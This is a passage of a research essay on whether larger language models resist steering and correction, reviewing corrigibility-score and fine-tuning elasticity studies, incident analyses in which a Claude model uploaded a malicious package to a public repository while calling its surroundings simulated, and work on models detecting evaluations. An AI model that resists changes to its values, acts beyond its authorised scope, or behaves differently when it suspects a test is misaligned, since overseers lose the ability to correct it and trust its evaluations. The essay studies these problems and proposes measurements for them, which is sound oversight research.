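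Goals are harder to test than habits. Mazeika and colleagues asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome, meaning a number for how strongly the model favours it. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

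P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled difference into a probability. A large difference in averages gives a probability near 1, and no difference gives one half.

Models' preferences became more consistent with scale. The paper mostly uses accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, as its measure of scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

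To test openness to change, Mazeika and colleagues added outcomes about the model's own future preferences. For a model that prefers A to B, the added outcome is a future in which it prefers B to A. The severity of this reversal is the gap between the model's present utilities for A and B. The corrigibility score is the correlation, over many pairs, between a reversal's severity and its utility to the model. A lower score means the model dislikes a reversal more when it affects a more strongly held preference. Scores fell as models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models are less inclined to accept substantial changes to their values.

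The fall in scores may partly come from the larger models' greater consistency. Random errors in two measurements pull the correlation between them towards zero. Suppose a small and a large model have the same true correlation of −0.6, but only a quarter of the variation in the small model's measured severities and utilities is real, compared with 90% in the large model's. The measured correlations would be about −0.15 and −0.54, so the large model would look much less open to change even though both have the same underlying attitude. Correcting for this error would show how much of the trend remains.

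The score is also based only on choices between descriptions of the future, so it doesn't measure how a model responds to an operator's instructions or to retraining. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results don't show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values. They also retrained a model's preferences to resemble those of a simulated citizen assembly, and report that the change reduced its political bias and carried over to new scenarios. At least some of these preferences can therefore be changed by further training.

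Their results do give some reason to take stated preferences seriously. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Whether stable preferences are bad depends on what they are. Larger models gave lower ratings than smaller models did to outcomes that gave AIs coercive power, and most people would want that preference to survive an attempt to reverse it.

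### Changing the model by retraining

A prompt works against a model's priors within one conversation, while fine-tuning can change the priors themselves for all later conversations. A model could be hard to steer with one method and easy to steer with the other. Evidence about fine-tuning therefore can't show whether larger models are harder to steer with prompts, but it is relevant to the fourth step of the argument, where retraining is the remaining remedy.

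Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied whether changes made by fine-tuning last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to stay close to their pretrained behaviour and to return to it when later training disturbs them.

In the first experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on three datasets and saved three versions of each model along the way. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is consistent with a pull towards the pretrained model, but the earlier versions may also have written more predictable text, which would lower the loss by itself.

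The effect did not grow with size here. Averaged over nine comparisons, the difference in loss was 0.024 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 0.022 for the 13-billion-parameter one.

In their second experiment, Ji and colleagues did find an effect of size. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the desired behaviour faster at first and then more slowly. The same pattern appeared in TinyLlama when its pretraining text increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

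Ji and colleagues interpret the fast early loss as a rebound towards pretraining. Larger models may instead learn more from each example, and so would pick up the opposite behaviour quickly whether or not it resembled their pretrained behaviour. Fine-tuning them towards a third, unrelated behaviour could distinguish between these explanations. If fast learning is the cause, larger models may be easier to correct by retraining as well as to corrupt.

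Ji and colleagues' theory doesn't establish whether larger models are harder to steer away from their priors. It treats a language model as a compressor of its training data. If the pretraining text is k times as large as the alignment data, the theorem implies that a little new data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. This ratio depends on the amounts of data, so it doesn't predict the effect of parameter count. The theorem also assumes that the model fits all the data together, but developers pretrain first and fine-tune afterwards. The paper leaves a quantitative test of whether elasticity grows with parameter count to future work.

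Arora and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for very small networks, where the larger ones took more fine-tuning to change. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can't assume a correction will survive further fine-tuning, which is a particular concern for models whose weights anyone can download and modify. Neither study shows that developers will lose the ability to retrain large models.

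### Two observations of current systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated.

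The model could recognise evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of cases.

The model was partly following its prompt when it kept believing it was in a simulation, because the prompt opened with the false statement that there was no internet access. Its training had probably taught it that such exercises are simulated, and its own earlier reasoning, by then part of the context, also supported that conclusion. All three conflicted with the evidence from the tools, and the incident can't show whether the prior or something in the context led the model to discount it. Changing the opening statement while keeping everything else the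 same would help to separate their effects.

Anthropic's follow-up experiments suggest that momentum was important. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, in 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder.

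Stronger hints that the systems were real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. At one point, they raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often. When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by its original route in any replay.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In simulated replications, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser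 degree.

None of these experiments compares models of different sizes within one family. Among Anthropic's models, newer ones did better. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that changes in training caused the general decline in biased reasoning.

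The second observation is that models can doubt the scenarios they are given. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Evaluators need models to believe their scenarios, because good behaviour from a model that suspects a test may not show how it would behave otherwise.

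The prior and the prompt are easier to tell apart here, because the scenario is presented as real. The suspicion that it isn't must come from something else, perhaps training or clues in the scenario, such as details that are too convenient. The suspicion was also correct, so it is hardly a failure to read the context, and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it.

### What a developer could measure

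A developer would learn little about control from a model's accuracy on a test of false capitals. The measurements in the table are closer to what operators and evaluators need to know, and a developer could repeat them at every model size.

| Measurement | Method | Worrying trend as size increases |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of corrections | On tasks the model can do both ways, compare its margins with and without the operator's instruction | Pull grows by more nats than push |
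| Sensitivity to source | Put the same instruction in the system prompt, a user's message and a retrieved document | The model follows all three at similar rates |
| Persistence | Vary the number of turns between an instruction and the moment it applies | The effect fades sooner |
| Use of evidence | Have the model judge the same evidence alone and in the middle of a task | The two judgements differ more |
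| Durability of retraining | Count the examples needed to train a behaviour in, to train it out and to teach an unrelated one | Undoing a correction gets easier relative to learning something unrelated |
| Evaluation invariance | Compare behaviour in similar situations that the model does and doesn't take for tests | The difference widens |

The last term comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the forum writer cheema (2026), where it means how similarly a model behaves when it believes it is being evaluated and when it doesn't. Anthropic's published figures cover only part of this. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. As cheema objects, these percentages don't show whether the choices became better or worse,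 or by how much.

Developers can run these comparisons better than outsiders because they can give models of every size the same training text and tuning. They should also record how often each instruction fails, since a change from one failure in 1,000 to one in 100 would barely show in a chart of average accuracy.
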